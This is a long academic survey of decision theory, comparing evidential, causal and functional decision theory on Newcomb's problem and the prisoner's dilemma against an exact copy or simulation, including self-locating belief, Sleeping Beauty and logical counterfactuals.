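Leslie's reply to the dominance argument uses a prisoner who sits opposite a computer replica of himself. Each has a CONFESS button and a DON'T button, and the payoffs, in minutes of freedom, are like those in the standard table. The prisoner tests the replica by biting his tongue while waving his arms anticlockwise, and it makes the same movements. Leslie then replaces the replica with an actor who watches the prisoner and tries to imitate him. The actor may make a mistake, so all four combinations of choices are possible,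 and whatever the actor does, the prisoner still does better by confessing. Yet nobody should confess, because confessing will very probably make the actor confess too.

Leslie would push DON'T even if the actor got it wrong 49% of the time. The formula supports the same choice, because when q is 0.51, DON'T is worth 510,000 minutes and CONFESS is worth 491,000.

A causal decision theorist also pushes DON'T against the actor, since there the first choice affects the second. So the example doesn't refute CDT, but it shows that the payoff table alone can't justify defecting. The argument for defecting also needs the premise that only causal links between the choices count. *Egan and Agents*, which proposes a modified EDT, builds a similar premise into a test. In the test, the agent hypothetically holds fixed a feature that matters to her and is correlated with her act but causally independent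 of it. According to the paper, the test shows that EDT misleads people in Newcomb cases. With an exact copy, though, holding the copy's choice fixed also fixes the agent's, which leaves her no options to compare.

In his 2014 book defending EDT, Ahmed argues that because CDT requires causal information that EDT can do without, the burden is on CDT's supporters to show that this information leads to better choices. In one of his cases, a medieval soldier on the eve of a battle can spend his last thirty florins on armour or on getting drunk. A predictor tells him that he will be dead by the end of the next day. Such predictions are right 99% of the time, whether or not the person wears armour. Armour does protect people, but buying it gives the soldier no more reason to expect to survive, so EDT recommends getting drunk. That seems sensible, although Ahmed allows that CDT may not give a definite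 verdict to compare it with.

### Price's proposal

Huw Price thinks that causal and evidential theorists need not disagree about cases like Newcomb's problem. His argument starts from Lewis's view that someone who knows the chance of an event should be exactly that confident that it will happen, unless she has evidence that chances don't capture, such as a reliable crystal ball. In that case she should follow the crystal ball.

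Price applies this to a bet on a fair coin. God offers you $100 if you bet on heads and win, or $50 if you bet on tails and win. Satan then tells you, truthfully, that when you bet, the coin lands tails about 99% of the time. Betting on heads is now worth $1 and betting on tails $49.50. Under Lewis's rule about evidence, you should use Satan's information, so you should bet on tails.

Suppose God now lets you decline to bet. Satan's information is now about what happens if you perform a certain act, and Lewis designed his version of CDT to ignore such information. His theory therefore uses the 50% chance again and recommends heads. Nobody would decline a free bet, so adding the option shouldn't change which side to bet on. Lewis can avoid the reversal only by giving up his rule about evidence or his version of CDT.

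Price would give up the assumption that causal and evidential dependence are separate. He suggests that causal beliefs are beliefs about how confident an agent should be of each outcome given each of her acts, judged from her own standpoint as she deliberates. If taking one box is good evidence of the million, then from that standpoint the million depends causally on taking one box. By the same reasoning, the copy's choice depends causally on the agent's, and P(s | do(a)) equals P(s | a). A follower of CDT would then cooperate for the same reason as a follower of EDT.

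Price expects the objection that this only changes what "causation" means. He would let people keep a narrower notion on which the million does not depend causally on the choice. Newcomb's problem is then a rare case in which rational choice does not follow causal beliefs, and the rational choice is still to take one box. His main claim is that causal beliefs matter to choice because they guide these conditional probabilities, which Lewis denied.

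It is less clear that the proposal covers copies. Price sides with the one-boxers about the most supernatural predictors, but with the two-boxers about more realistic cases. A copy isn't supernatural, since the shared program explains why the two choices match. But knowing this doesn't weaken the agent's evidence, because she doesn't know what the program will do until she has decided. This seems a good reason to group the copy with the supernatural predictors.

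Wolfgang Spohn offers another way for a causal theorist to cooperate. He had been a convinced two-boxer since 1976, but came to feel that "this must be poor rationality that complains about the reward for irrationality". He represents the agent's decision as a separate node in the causal diagram, before her act. If the decision causes both the act and the prediction, then deciding on one box causes the million to be there, and CDT recommends it. He counts evidence from one's acts only when it arises in this way. His account requires an agent standing in front of the boxes to have been committed to taking one all along, perhaps without ever having thought about it, and he admits that this may be its weak part. With copies, the commitment would have to predate the copying.

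### Being unsure of one's own choice

The usual definition of the conditional probability P(s | a) is P(s and a) divided by P(a). If P(a) is 0, the division is impossible, so an agent can use EDT's formula only for acts that she gives some chance of performing. But what a deterministic program will do on a given input is a matter of logic, and textbook probability theory assigns probability 1 to every logical truth. An agent who met that standard and knew her own program and input would be certain of her choice before she made it. She would give the alternative probability 0, so EDT's formula could not evaluate it. CDT avoids the problem because an intervention can set the act to anything, however improbable. Christiano (2018) defends EDT, but *EDT vs CDT 2* calls this an important argument for CDT.

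Probabilities close to 0 and 1 cause trouble too. Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, defines an equilibrium in which the players share one set of probabilities for all the combinations of their acts, and each does what has the highest conditional expected utility. Where an act has probability 0, he gives it a small positive probability and lets that shrink towards 0. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both turn out to be equilibria of a single prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs in the standard table, the agent's beliefs could be either of these:

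- She is almost certain that both will cooperate, and thinks that if she does defect, the other player will too. Cooperating is worth about $1,000,000 and defecting $1,000.
- She is almost certain that both will defect, and thinks that if she does cooperate, she will be alone. Defecting is worth about $1,000 and cooperating almost nothing.

In each case, EDT supports what the agent already expects to do. Spohn therefore finds it "too quick" to argue that similar players should cooperate simply because their choices match, since mutual defection is also a match. If the agent gives an act a probability of exactly 0, her other beliefs don't limit what she may expect from it, and EDT can then recommend anything. Someone certain she will take $5 instead of $10 could believe that taking the $10 would ruin her, and she would never find out she was wrong.

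An agent who is certain that her copy will match her can't hold the second set of beliefs, because the copy cooperates whenever she does, however unlikely she is to cooperate. If she isn't certain of a match, EDT recommends cooperating only if she is unsure where their shared reasoning leads. Suppose that both players are sure to decide to cooperate, but that each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of pressing the wrong button. If the agent defects, her hand must have slipped, and the copy's almost certainly did not. Defecting is then worth $1,000,000 and cooperating $999,000, so EDT prefers defecting by the same $1,000 as CDT. If she instead thinks there is a 10% chance that their shared reasoning will end in defecting, a defection is much more likely to come from the reasoning than from a slip. The copy will then match it about 99% of the time, and EDT recommends cooperating.

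Some philosophers deny that she can have any such probabilities. Spohn argued in 1977 that people have no probabilities for the acts they are choosing between, and Isaac Levi defended the same view under the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". One argument is that your willingness to bet on your own act doesn't reveal a probability, because it depends on the size of the gain and not on the odds. Suppose act A is worth $100 to you and act B $110. If a bet that costs $10 pays you $40 for doing A, you should buy it and do A, because the net gain of $30 is more than the $10 you lose by giving up B. A bet that costs $1 and pays $4 has the same odds, but you should refuse it, because the net gain of $3 is less than that $10.

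Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, is not persuaded that deliberating rules out predicting oneself, but he argues that EDT could survive even if it did. The agent can be certain that the copy will cooperate if she does without having any probability for her own cooperating, provided that her probabilities could be extended to a complete and consistent set. He warns that the conditional probabilities of each player's act given the other's can together fix the missing probabilities. An agent who gives a 90% chance of a match whichever player's act she conditions on must, by his equations, give her own cooperating a probability of one half. With an exact copy, the same equations allow any value, so she can be certain of the match and still leave her own choice open.

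EDT therefore needs to allow for uncertainty about logical facts, which textbook probability theory leaves out. Someone who has not yet worked out whether 8,051 is prime has this kind of uncertainty, and can still sensibly bet on the answer. Every reasoner with limited time is uncertain about many such facts, often including her own decisions.

It also differs from both additions that people call exotic. The agent supposes that her program turns out to output "cooperate", which for all she knows it will, rather than supposing that it gives an output it doesn't give. Nor does she ignore anything she has learned, because she hasn't yet learned what she will choose. Yudkowsky and Soares object that EDT uses conditional probabilities where it should use counterfactuals, but the exact copy gives no reason to prefer counterfactuals while the agent is undecided. An agent who could prove in advance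 that she was going to defect could not condition on cooperating, and would need a logical counterfactual to ask what she would get by cooperating.

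## Causal decision theory for an agent unsure which copy she is

The dominance argument for taking both boxes assumes that the agent is facing the real boxes, after the predictor has decided their contents. If the predictor works by simulating people, she may have no way to know whether she is. She could be the simulation, in which case the predictor hasn't decided yet and her choice will cause the million to be there or not. Several writers have concluded that a follower of CDT can take one box without giving up any part of the theory.

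Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, came to this idea by asking how anyone could predict people so accurately. Any part of a person's memory might affect a hard decision, so he thinks the only plausible method is to measure her brain in detail and simulate what it will do. On a functionalist view of the mind, consciousness depends on how a system works, not what it is made of, so the simulation is conscious, and it can't tell that it isn't the real person. Neal had written a paper on this about twenty years earlier, which the journal *Mind* rejected.

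Aaronson reached the same conclusion independently in a 2005 blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*. An agent could decide to take one box if the words running through her head have an odd number of letters. A predictor who can foresee that could foresee anything else about her, so Aaronson calls the prediction task "you-complete". When one reader doubted that predicting a person's behavior requires a complete emulation of her, Aaronson replied that he was defining a complete emulation as anything that can make the prediction. The reader then suggested that predicting a small part of the brain might be enough. Aaronson answered that the agent could base her choice on any feeling or memory she liked, so whoever can predict the choice can predict the rest. The claim holds under his definition, but the definition leaves open whether a predictor's model must contain anyone the agent could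 be.

Suppose the agent gives even odds to being the simulation, and that whichever she is, she wants the real person to end up with as much money as possible. If she is the simulation, taking one box gains the real person $1,000,000. If she is real, it costs $1,000. The advantage of taking one box is therefore:

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

This is still CDT's formula, except that the states of the world now specify which of the two agents she is. A belief about which of several otherwise indistinguishable agents, places or times is one's own is called a self-locating belief. Taking one box is better as long as she gives more than one chance in 1,001 to being the simulation.

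*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) shows that CDT's $499,500 advantage for taking one box doesn't depend on how accurate the simulation is. EDT's advantage is $999,000 multiplied by the accuracy, so it is almost twice as large when the accuracy is close to 1. The two differ because CDT counts only what this agent's act causes, while EDT also counts what the act indicates about the other agent's choice.

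The argument that appeals to a friend who can see into the opaque box no longer supports taking both boxes. If the agent is the simulation, her friend may not really be there. Neal thinks a friend who is there and understands the situation will advise her to take one box.

### Whose money the copies want

The sum above assumes that the simulated agent's goal is still to maximize what the "you" in the real world can expect to earn, as Aaronson said when a reader pressed him about living in a simulated world. A mathematics student who arrived at the idea separately concedes in the post *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* that the argument may fail here, but thinks a designer would want to build an agent with that goal.

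Carlsmith discusses the argument under the heading of identity crises and asks what happens without the assumption. Suppose the predictor switches the simulation off as soon as it has chosen, and each agent cares only about herself. She gets nothing if she is the simulation, whatever she does, and gains $1,000 by taking both boxes if she is real. At even odds, taking both boxes is worth an average of $500 more than taking one, whatever she expects the other agent to choose.

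Neal agrees that CDT recommends taking both boxes to such an agent, but he doubts that her selfishness is coherent. He says it would require her to care about herself separately from any concern for people who resemble her. Since who she is changes from minute to minute, he thinks such selfishness would also leave her with no concern for her future self.

That doesn't seem to follow. A person's future self develops from her present self, but the real participant doesn't develop from the simulation, so someone can consistently care about one relation and not the other. Carlsmith adds that decision theorists don't usually object to what an agent wants, only to how she pursues it. Neal's argument would also remove the dilemma between exact copies, because if close resemblance were enough to make the agent care about someone, each copy would care about the other's winnings.

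The same assumption decides the copy case. Say that someone has copied Ann, that both players remember being Ann, and that neither can tell which of them is the original. The table gives the causal gain from cooperating instead of defecting, using the standard payoffs:

| | If she is Ann | If she is the copy | At even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both want Ann to have the money** | −$1,000 | +$1,000,000 | +$499,500 |
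| **Each wants the money for herself** | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |

In the top row, the copy's cooperation sends Ann a million dollars, just as the simulation's choice of one box does in Newcomb's problem, and the calculation is the same. In the bottom row, cooperating costs the agent $1,000 whoever she is, so CDT recommends defecting however unsure she is of her identity.

The bottom row is the twin dilemma as Carlsmith states it, and CDT's advice there is his main reason for denying that uncertainty about identity can rescue the theory. Neal doesn't extend the simulation argument to the prisoner's dilemma. His example has two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, with the standard payoffs and no concern for each other, and he thinks both should defect. Alice and Sue are only similar, so he doesn't have to say what he would tell an exact copy to do.

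Even the top row depends on the agent not knowing which copy she is. Carlsmith imagines giving her a blue hat and her copy a red one. She then knows which one she is, but the hats may not change how either reasons, so their choices can remain closely correlated. He thinks she should still cooperate. He says the same of a case where someone alters the copy's goals during the copying, so that it wants paperclips while she wants a flourishing utopia. In both cases she knows she is not the other player, so CDT can't use uncertainty about which one she is as a reason to cooperate.

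A predictor might also work without a simulation, going by the agent's genes or by what many similar people have done. Neal accepts this, and thinks the agent should take both boxes when the prediction rests on statistics about groups of people. He regards that as the right answer rather than a failure of CDT.

Carlsmith's last objection is that the possibility of being a simulation isn't what persuades him to take one box. He imagines practicing with play money until he is convinced that the opaque box is full whenever he takes it alone. With real money, he would then take one box without thinking about simulations. This objection describes his own motive, and CDT could still reach the right answer for a different reason. Neal argues, by contrast, that if a predictor could be nearly perfect only by simulating the agent, the appeal of taking one box against such a predictor is no evidence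 for EDT, because CDT gives the same advice in that case.

The even odds are also harder to interpret when the copies are two runs of one program. Neal asks whether running an artificial intelligence and its duplicate on two computers, in identical artificial environments, produces two conscious beings or only one, and he leaves the question open. If there is only one, "which of them am I?" may have no answer to which even odds could apply. He points out that a barely perceptible difference in color between the two environments would seem to turn one being into two.

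### Halving and thirding

When the number of copies depends on chance, it is less obvious how the agent should divide her confidence among them. The standard example is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Elga described in 2000. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday and then put her back to sleep. If the coin landed tails, they also erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. The problem is how confident she should be, on waking, that the coin landed heads.

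Halvers answer 1/2, because Beauty knew all along that she would wake at least once and has learned nothing new. Thirders answer 1/3, because only a third of the wakings would follow heads if the experiment were repeated many times.

Neal, a thirder, uses a bet to support his side. At each waking Beauty can accept a bet that pays her $2 if the coin landed tails and costs her $3 if it landed heads. A halver who looks only at the bet in front of her expects to lose 50 cents and refuses. A thirder expects to gain 33 cents and accepts. Over the whole experiment, accepting wins $4 on tails and loses $3 on heads, so it is worth 50 cents on average, and Beauty would want on Sunday to accept. (A halver who follows EDT can also accept, because she treats her choice on one waking as a sign of her choice on the other and so counts the full $4.)

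In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) apply the two rules to a Newcomb predictor who is right 75% of the time. The predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it decides at random whether to fill the opaque box. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the opaque box only if the simulation takes that box alone. A halver assigns a probability of 1/4 to being the simulation, and a thirder assigns 1/3. With the usual sums of money, CDT recommends taking only the opaque box under either probability.

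The two rules disagree if the transparent box holds more, for example $400,000. Judged before anything happens, always taking one box is worth $750,000 on average, and always taking both is worth $650,000. A thirder who follows CDT also takes one box, which by her calculation is better by about $67,000, but a halver who follows CDT takes both, which by her calculation is better by $50,000.

This is an instance of a general result that Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1997. A policy is ex ante optimal if it has the highest expected value as judged before any observation, counting everything that depends on the policy. If everything that depends on the agent's policy is an exact copy of her, and she and her copies all serve the same goal, then CDT combined with thirding always allows the ex ante optimal policy. Cooper and colleagues also credit Jessica Taylor, who in 2016 connected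 this kind of causal reasoning with the policies that updateless theories choose.

### The twin who wakes twice

Cooper and colleagues ask whether the same approach works when the other player is not an exact copy. They describe the link between the players with a dependence function, F. If the agent cooperates with probability p, the other player cooperates with probability F(p). For an exact copy, F(p) is p. For the 75% predictor, where cooperating means choosing one box, F(p) is 0.25 + 0.5p.

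Their main example has twins named Dorothea and Theodora, who have robbed a bank. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if she alone defects and 0 if she alone cooperates. The catch is that Theodora will wake twice to make her decision, with a drug preventing her from remembering the first waking. If she defects on either occasion, that counts as defecting. Dorothea can randomize, and thinks Theodora is similar to her but more indecisive. On each waking, Theodora will cooperate with probability:

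F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

This curve is what would result if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea each time she woke, then did what the majority did with probability 5/6 and the opposite with probability 1/6. Over the two wakings there would be six simulations and one real Dorothea. By thirding, Dorothea should be 1/7 confident that she is the real one and 6/7 confident that she is a simulation.

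She can now work out what cooperating causes. If she is herself, it costs her 2. If she is a simulation, her choice matters only when the other two simulations on that waking disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). In that event, cooperating raises Theodora's chance of cooperating from 1/6 to 5/6. Even then it gains Dorothea 3 only if Theodora cooperates on her other waking too, which has probability F(p). The causal gain from cooperating is therefore:

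(6/7) × 3 × F(p) × (4/3)p(1 − p) − (1/7) × 2

CDT allows a policy if, when the agent expects to follow it, no other act looks better to her than the ones it calls for. Philosophers call such a policy ratifiable. Dorothea has three ratifiable policies: cooperating about 88% of the time, which is the ex ante optimal policy and is worth about 2.19 to her; defecting for certain, which is worth 2.08; and cooperating about 36% of the time, which is worth 1.68 and is the worst policy available. CDT rules out cooperating for certain, because if all the other simulations are sure to cooperate, no single one can change the majority.

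### Which policies CDT allows

The worst policy passes CDT's test because the test considers only slight changes in policy. Cooper and colleagues prove that in problems like Dorothea's, CDT allows exactly those policies from which no slight shift towards any act would raise the ex ante value at a positive rate. The ex ante optimal policy always meets this condition, since otherwise a slight shift would improve on it. A policy at the bottom of a valley in the ex ante value curve also meets it, because the curve is flat there. Defecting for certain meets it too if the ex ante value would fall with a little cooperation before rising with more.

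With an exact copy, the standard payoffs and a shared goal, this causes no trouble. The ex ante value rises steadily with p, and CDT allows only cooperation. Trouble arises when several simulations have to act together to affect the outcome. For a predictor who runs three simulations and goes by the majority, Neal finds that the best policy is to take one box with a probability of about 0.9998, which is worth eight cents more than always taking one box. His formula also implies that an agent who is certain all four versions of her will take both boxes should expect to gain $250 from taking both. CDT therefore allows her to stay with a policy that earns the real person $1,000, although another allowed policy would earn a million. An agent who follows EDT and expects the others to share her policy would not stay with it, because she compares what all four would earn under each policy.

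Cooper and colleagues extend their result beyond the dependence functions that a fixed number of simulations can reproduce exactly, which must be polynomials of a certain kind. If a function is continuous, meaning it has no jumps, a growing number of simulations can approximate it as closely as one likes, and some of the policies that CDT allows in these approximations approach the ex ante optimal ones. If it is differentiable, meaning it has a slope everywhere, no simulations are needed. Instead, the agent's confidence that she is some other part of the world can depend on how strongly that part responds to her policy. Cooper and colleagues call this "Generalised Generalised Thirding" and prove that CDT combined with it always allows the ex ante optimal policy.

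The guarantee fails if the dependence function can jump. Cooper and colleagues prove that in some problems where it does, CDT rules out the only ex ante optimal policy, whatever the agent's self-locating beliefs, as long as they meet two modest conditions. First, she must give some probability to being each exact copy of herself that might exist, and expect her choice to affect what that copy does. Second, she must give no probability to being in a situation that has no chance of arising.

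Suppose a predictor reads the agent's program twice, and each time predicts that she will take one box only if she is certain to. It leaves the opaque box empty only if both predictions are that she will take two. The ex ante optimal policy is to take one box for certain, because even a tiny chance of taking both would empty the box. But an agent who expects to follow that policy sees no causal reason to. If she is one of the predictions, switching to two boxes would do no harm, since the other prediction would still fill the box. If she is the real agent, she gains $1,000 by taking both. With Neal's three simulations, a slight shift in p was enough to make the best policy and CDT agree, but here any shift would empty the box and lose her a million dollars.

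Their results also require the parts of the world to randomize independently of one another once their policies are fixed. Cooper and colleagues show that this assumption cannot be dropped either.

### Whether this is ordinary reasoning

Causal decision theory is enough in the simplest case. An agent who knows that a predictor simulates people, and who wants the real person to be rich, needs only probabilities over physical events and a belief about where she is among them, not logical counterfactuals or an updateless policy. A reader's comment on *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* compares her to someone who knows from family lore that she is descended from a famous person, but not whether she is the grandchild or the great-grandchild. Nobody thinks that kind of uncertainty prevents a person from reasoning causally.

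The general method is harder to regard as ordinary. In a second version of the twins' story, Cooper and colleagues give Dorothea a drug that sometimes makes her choose at random, and change the dependence function to match. One of their methods then makes her 1/3 confident that she is Dorothea and 2/3 confident that she is Theodora, while another makes her 1/6 and 5/6 confident. Both allow the same policies, because each also adjusts what Dorothea expects her act to change if she is Theodora. But her evidence about who she is is the same in both calculations, so if these figures were ordinary beliefs about her identity, it should not be so easy to exchange one pair for the other.

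The agent's uncertainty about which copy she is may also conflict with what she can see. Cooper and colleagues point out that if the twins wear shoes of different colors, an agent who rules out being the other twin may be unable to reach the ex ante optimal policy by causal reasoning. They therefore want theories that let her give some probability to being someone whose observations differ from her own. It is hard to see what evidence could support that probability, apart from the correlation between the twins' choices.

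EDT already relies on that correlation. Cooper and colleagues define ex ante value by conditioning on the agent's policy, as a follower of EDT would, and Dorothea has to know how Theodora's choices vary with her own before she can work out who she might be. The self-locating beliefs put this evidence into a form that can be used in CDT. This is a mathematical achievement, but it gives Dorothea no independent reason to cooperate unless someone actually runs a simulation.

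The theorems also don't help two selfish copies. Each problem in the paper gives the agent a single utility function, which she applies wherever she thinks she might be. Dorothea wants a short prison sentence for Dorothea, and the calculation assumes she would want the same thing if she turned out to be a simulation in Theodora's head. If she would instead want a short sentence for whoever she turned out to be, her case would match the bottom row of Ann's table, where cooperating costs $1,000 in either room.

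## Functional decision theory: choosing the output of a shared procedure

Two selfish copies who follow FDT cooperate, and neither has to consider which copy she is. Each asks what the procedure they both run should output. As Yudkowsky and Soares describe it, the agent recognizes that her twin is following the same reasoning, so she gets $1,000,000 if that reasoning leads to cooperation and $1,000 if it leads to defection. She prefers the million, so she cooperates.

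The idea took shape mostly outside academic philosophy. Gary Drescher's 2006 book *Good and Real* proposed a similar way of deciding. Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) asked readers to imagine being an AI that can read its own source code, has a string containing all its memories and sensory data, and must choose an output string. The post led to updateless decision theory. Yudkowsky was meanwhile developing "timeless decision theory", which he summed up in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* as choosing as though one controlled the logical output of an abstract computation. His *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) presented it as an extension of the diagrams that causal theorists use.

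Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, credit Spohn with finding the same idea independently in his 2012 paper, where the agent's decision causes both her act and the prediction. Altair (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, sees only a partial likeness, because Spohn's earlier work with such diagrams did not secure cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma. (Spohn's dependency equilibria allow mutual cooperation, but they allow mutual defection as well.)

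### Two calculators

If two working calculators are both adding 6,288 and 1,048, anyone who sees one display 7,336 can be nearly sure that the other will too, although neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behavior of two physical systems subjunctively depends on a function when both systems compute it. An agent and her exact copy are like the two calculators, except that they are computing a decision instead of a sum.

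Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that one of the calculators is on the other side of the universe, built by aliens who discovered arithmetic for themselves. The two calculators would still agree, but it would be odd to call the link between them causal. This is their reply to the suggestion that the calculators agree because of an ordinary common cause, since the people who built them learned the same arithmetic.

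In functional decision theory, causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence, which holds when one thing would have been different if another had been. A scribe who writes down what a calculator in Paris displays would have written something else if the calculator had displayed something else. Coincidences don't count. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo.

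Altair uses a similar example to show that a reasoner needs such links even when she has nothing to decide. Mayan engineers use a machine made of ropes and pegs to multiply 758,439 by 990,452, and Chinese mapmakers use an automatic abacus to do the same. Someone who hasn't worked out the product is 50% confident that its third digit is even. If she learns that the abacus shows an odd third digit, she should become almost certain that the Mayan machine does too.

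Once she knows that both machines multiply correctly, she can learn nothing more about their outputs from any history they share. An ordinary causal diagram therefore wrongly implies that the outputs are independent, and she would stay at 50%. Altair follows Yudkowsky in adding a node for the product itself, with an arrow to each machine's output.

This addition doesn't distinguish FDT from EDT, because a follower of EDT who has read her copy's program also needs a way to represent her uncertainty about its output. The difference is that a follower of FDT treats the output of her own procedure as the thing she sets.

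### The two equations

FDT uses the same do( ) operator as CDT, but applies it to a different node. Let V be the agent's utility, P her probabilities, G her diagram and x whatever she has observed. In slightly simplified notation, Yudkowsky and Soares have her choose the a that gives the highest value of:

- **CDT:** E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)
- **FDT:** E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

E stands for expected value. ACT is a physical event, such as pressing a button, while FDT(P, G, x) is the output of the theory's own procedure when it runs on her beliefs P, diagram G and observations x. The two theories also use x differently. A follower of CDT updates on what she sees, while for a follower of FDT, what she sees determines which of the procedure's outputs she is choosing. This second difference doesn't matter here, because both exact copies have seen the same things.

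Her diagram can contain a variable for the result of a calculation that uses the diagram, though this may make the equation look circular. She can name the result without knowing what it is, and computer scientists know how to write programs that contain accurate descriptions of themselves.

In the twin dilemma, she can calculate as follows:

1. She draws a node F for the procedure's output, with one arrow to her act and another to the copy's. Both acts have arrows to her payoff.
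2. She applies do(F = cooperate) and follows the arrows. Both players cooperate, and she gets $1,000,000.
3. She applies do(F = defect) and follows the same arrows. Both players defect, and she gets $1,000.
4. The first amount is larger, so the procedure outputs "cooperate".

The calculation doesn't use her initial probability that F is "cooperate". A follower of CDT can use the same diagram, but she intervenes on her act instead of on F, so she still defects.

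An agent who has followed the four steps can be nearly certain that her copy will cooperate, but she doesn't expect to collect $1,001,000 by defecting. To evaluate defecting, she must again set F to "defect", and the copy's act changes along with hers. She doesn't believe that any signal passes between the rooms or back in time.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the dominance argument for the same reason. In their view, it requires imagining that the agent's act changes while her decision function's output stays the same, which is like imagining that a working calculator shows 3,159 when the sum is still 7,336. They add that every theory has its own version of dominance, depending on what it holds fixed. If we hold fixed that the copy's act matches the agent's, cooperating dominates.

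In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a post based on his referee's report on the paper, Schwarz (2018) denies that causal theorists imagine any such thing. He says that when they ask what would happen if you took one box, they imagine your decision function outputting "one box". This is a good answer when the other party is a predictor who might be wrong, but it doesn't help with an exact copy. The copy computes the same function, so if your function had a different output, the copy's would too.

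### When the theories agree

Yudkowsky and Soares state a condition under which CDT, EDT and FDT all give the same advice. Whenever something in the agent's model is correlated with her act, the act must be the cause of the correlation. The only exception they allow is the output of her own procedure. If the condition holds, then:

E(V | a) = E(V | do(a)) = E(V | do(FDT(P, G) = a))

In most everyday choices, such as what to order for lunch, the agent causes nearly all the relevant events that are correlated with her act. In the twin dilemma, the copy's act is correlated with hers, but she doesn't cause it.

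EDT and FDT still agree about the twin dilemma, and the diagram with F in it shows why. If the agent conditions on her own cooperation, she learns that F is "cooperate", and from that she learns that the copy cooperates. No arrow points into F, so learning its value and setting it by intervention have the same consequences for everything below it:

P(copy cooperates | she cooperates) = P(copy cooperates | do(F = cooperate)) = 1

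The first probability can differ from the second if something else influences F and also matters to her, as when a lesion makes people want to smoke and also gives them cancer. Conditioning on F would then change her probability of having the lesion, but intervening on F would not. The first probability is also undefined if she is certain she won't cooperate, while the second is still defined because she can set F to "cooperate" however unlikely she thinks that is. Neither problem arises for an undecided agent who would learn nothing else important from her choice.

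### One kind of diagram for every theory

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) represents all these theories as operations on one kind of diagram. Each ordinary node, such as an act or a prediction, has a second node called its mechanism, which determines how the first node responds to its causes. A decision's mechanism is the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, for example, an arrow runs from the agent's rule to the prediction's mechanism, because a good predictor's forecasts depend on how the agent decides.

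In MacDermott and colleagues' version of the twin dilemma, both players have the same source code, which compiles into the same rule for each. The causal diagram depends on what it means to intervene on the agent's rule. If it means changing what the code compiles to in her machine alone, the twin's rule stays the same, and the shared code is a common cause of the two rules. MacDermott and colleagues call this kind of diagram physical. If it means changing what the code compiles to everywhere, an arrow runs from her rule to the twin's, and they call the diagram logical.

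They distinguish six theories:

| Theory | Operation | Diagram | Updates on observations | Against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EDT** | Condition on the act | Either | Yes | Cooperate |
| **CDT** | Intervene on the act | Physical | Yes | Defect |
| **Updateful FDT** | Intervene on the act | Logical | Yes | Cooperate |
| **Updateless EDT** | Condition on the rule | Either | No | Cooperate |
| **Updateless CDT** | Intervene on the rule | Physical | No | Defect |
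| **FDT** | Intervene on the rule | Logical | No | Cooperate |

The table separates the effects of the two additions that people call exotic, updatelessness and logical diagrams. Making a theory updateless never changes its answer in the last column, and MacDermott and colleagues point out that the same is true for a twin version of any game in which each player makes one choice without observing anything first. Replacing the physical diagram with a logical one changes the answer only for an agent who intervenes, because an agent who conditions cooperates under either diagram.

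Much of FDT is therefore ordinary. Like CDT, it maximizes expected utility by intervening on a diagram, and Altair describes the extra nodes as "an addendum to CDT". The unusual part is the arrow from the agent's rule to her twin's.

MacDermott and colleagues ask how an agent could find out whether such an arrow belongs there. To use EDT, she can watch similar agents in the same situation and record what they do and what they get. To use CDT, she can randomly assign acts to similar agents in an experiment, as long as no predictor can foresee the assignments. To use FDT, she would need to know how the world would look if the same code compiled differently everywhere, and nobody yet knows how to find this out, even in principle.

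They conclude that updateless EDT "is probably an adequate substitute for FDT", because they think the two theories disagree only about problems that philosophers suspect are badly defined. The updateless part has no effect against an exact copy, so ordinary EDT should be an adequate substitute in that case.

### The missing account of logical counterfactuals

FDT's equation takes the diagram G as an input. Yudkowsky and Soares first consider an operator that would take any mathematical sentence, true or false, and give the agent's probabilities supposing it is true. They don't know how to define one, so they assume the agent already has a diagram showing what depends on each mathematical fact, and they apply do( ) to that. Pearl worked out how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares have no such method for the arrows from mathematical facts. They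 call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

We can stipulate in a thought experiment that two players run the same program, but a real agent would have to discover this. Soares and Fallenstein ask how such an agent could recognize its own algorithm in a machine whose programmers had used another language or deliberately obscured the code.

Even if she could find every copy, she would still have to suppose that a function gives an output it doesn't give. Philosophers usually evaluate a claim about what would have happened by considering the possible worlds most similar to the actual one, but there is no possible world in which 6,288 and 1,048 add up to 3,159.

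Soares and Fallenstein also describe a method that uses proofs instead of a diagram. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looking for a proof that one of her outputs would lead to that outcome, and produces the first output for which she finds one. In the twin dilemma, she would find no proof that either output leads to $1,001,000. She would then find an easy proof that "cooperate" leads to $1,000,000, because her copy runs the same program, so she would cooperate. (The method is an idealization, since no computer can always tell whether a proof exists.)

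The method can fail when someone applies it to another program. Suppose a program always outputs "low", and that "high", "medium" and "low" would yield payoffs of 3, 2 and 1. One can easily prove that the program doesn't output "medium". In standard logic, a conditional with a false first part is true whatever its second part is. One can therefore also prove that if the program outputs "medium", the payoff is 3, so the method may identify "medium" as the best choice.

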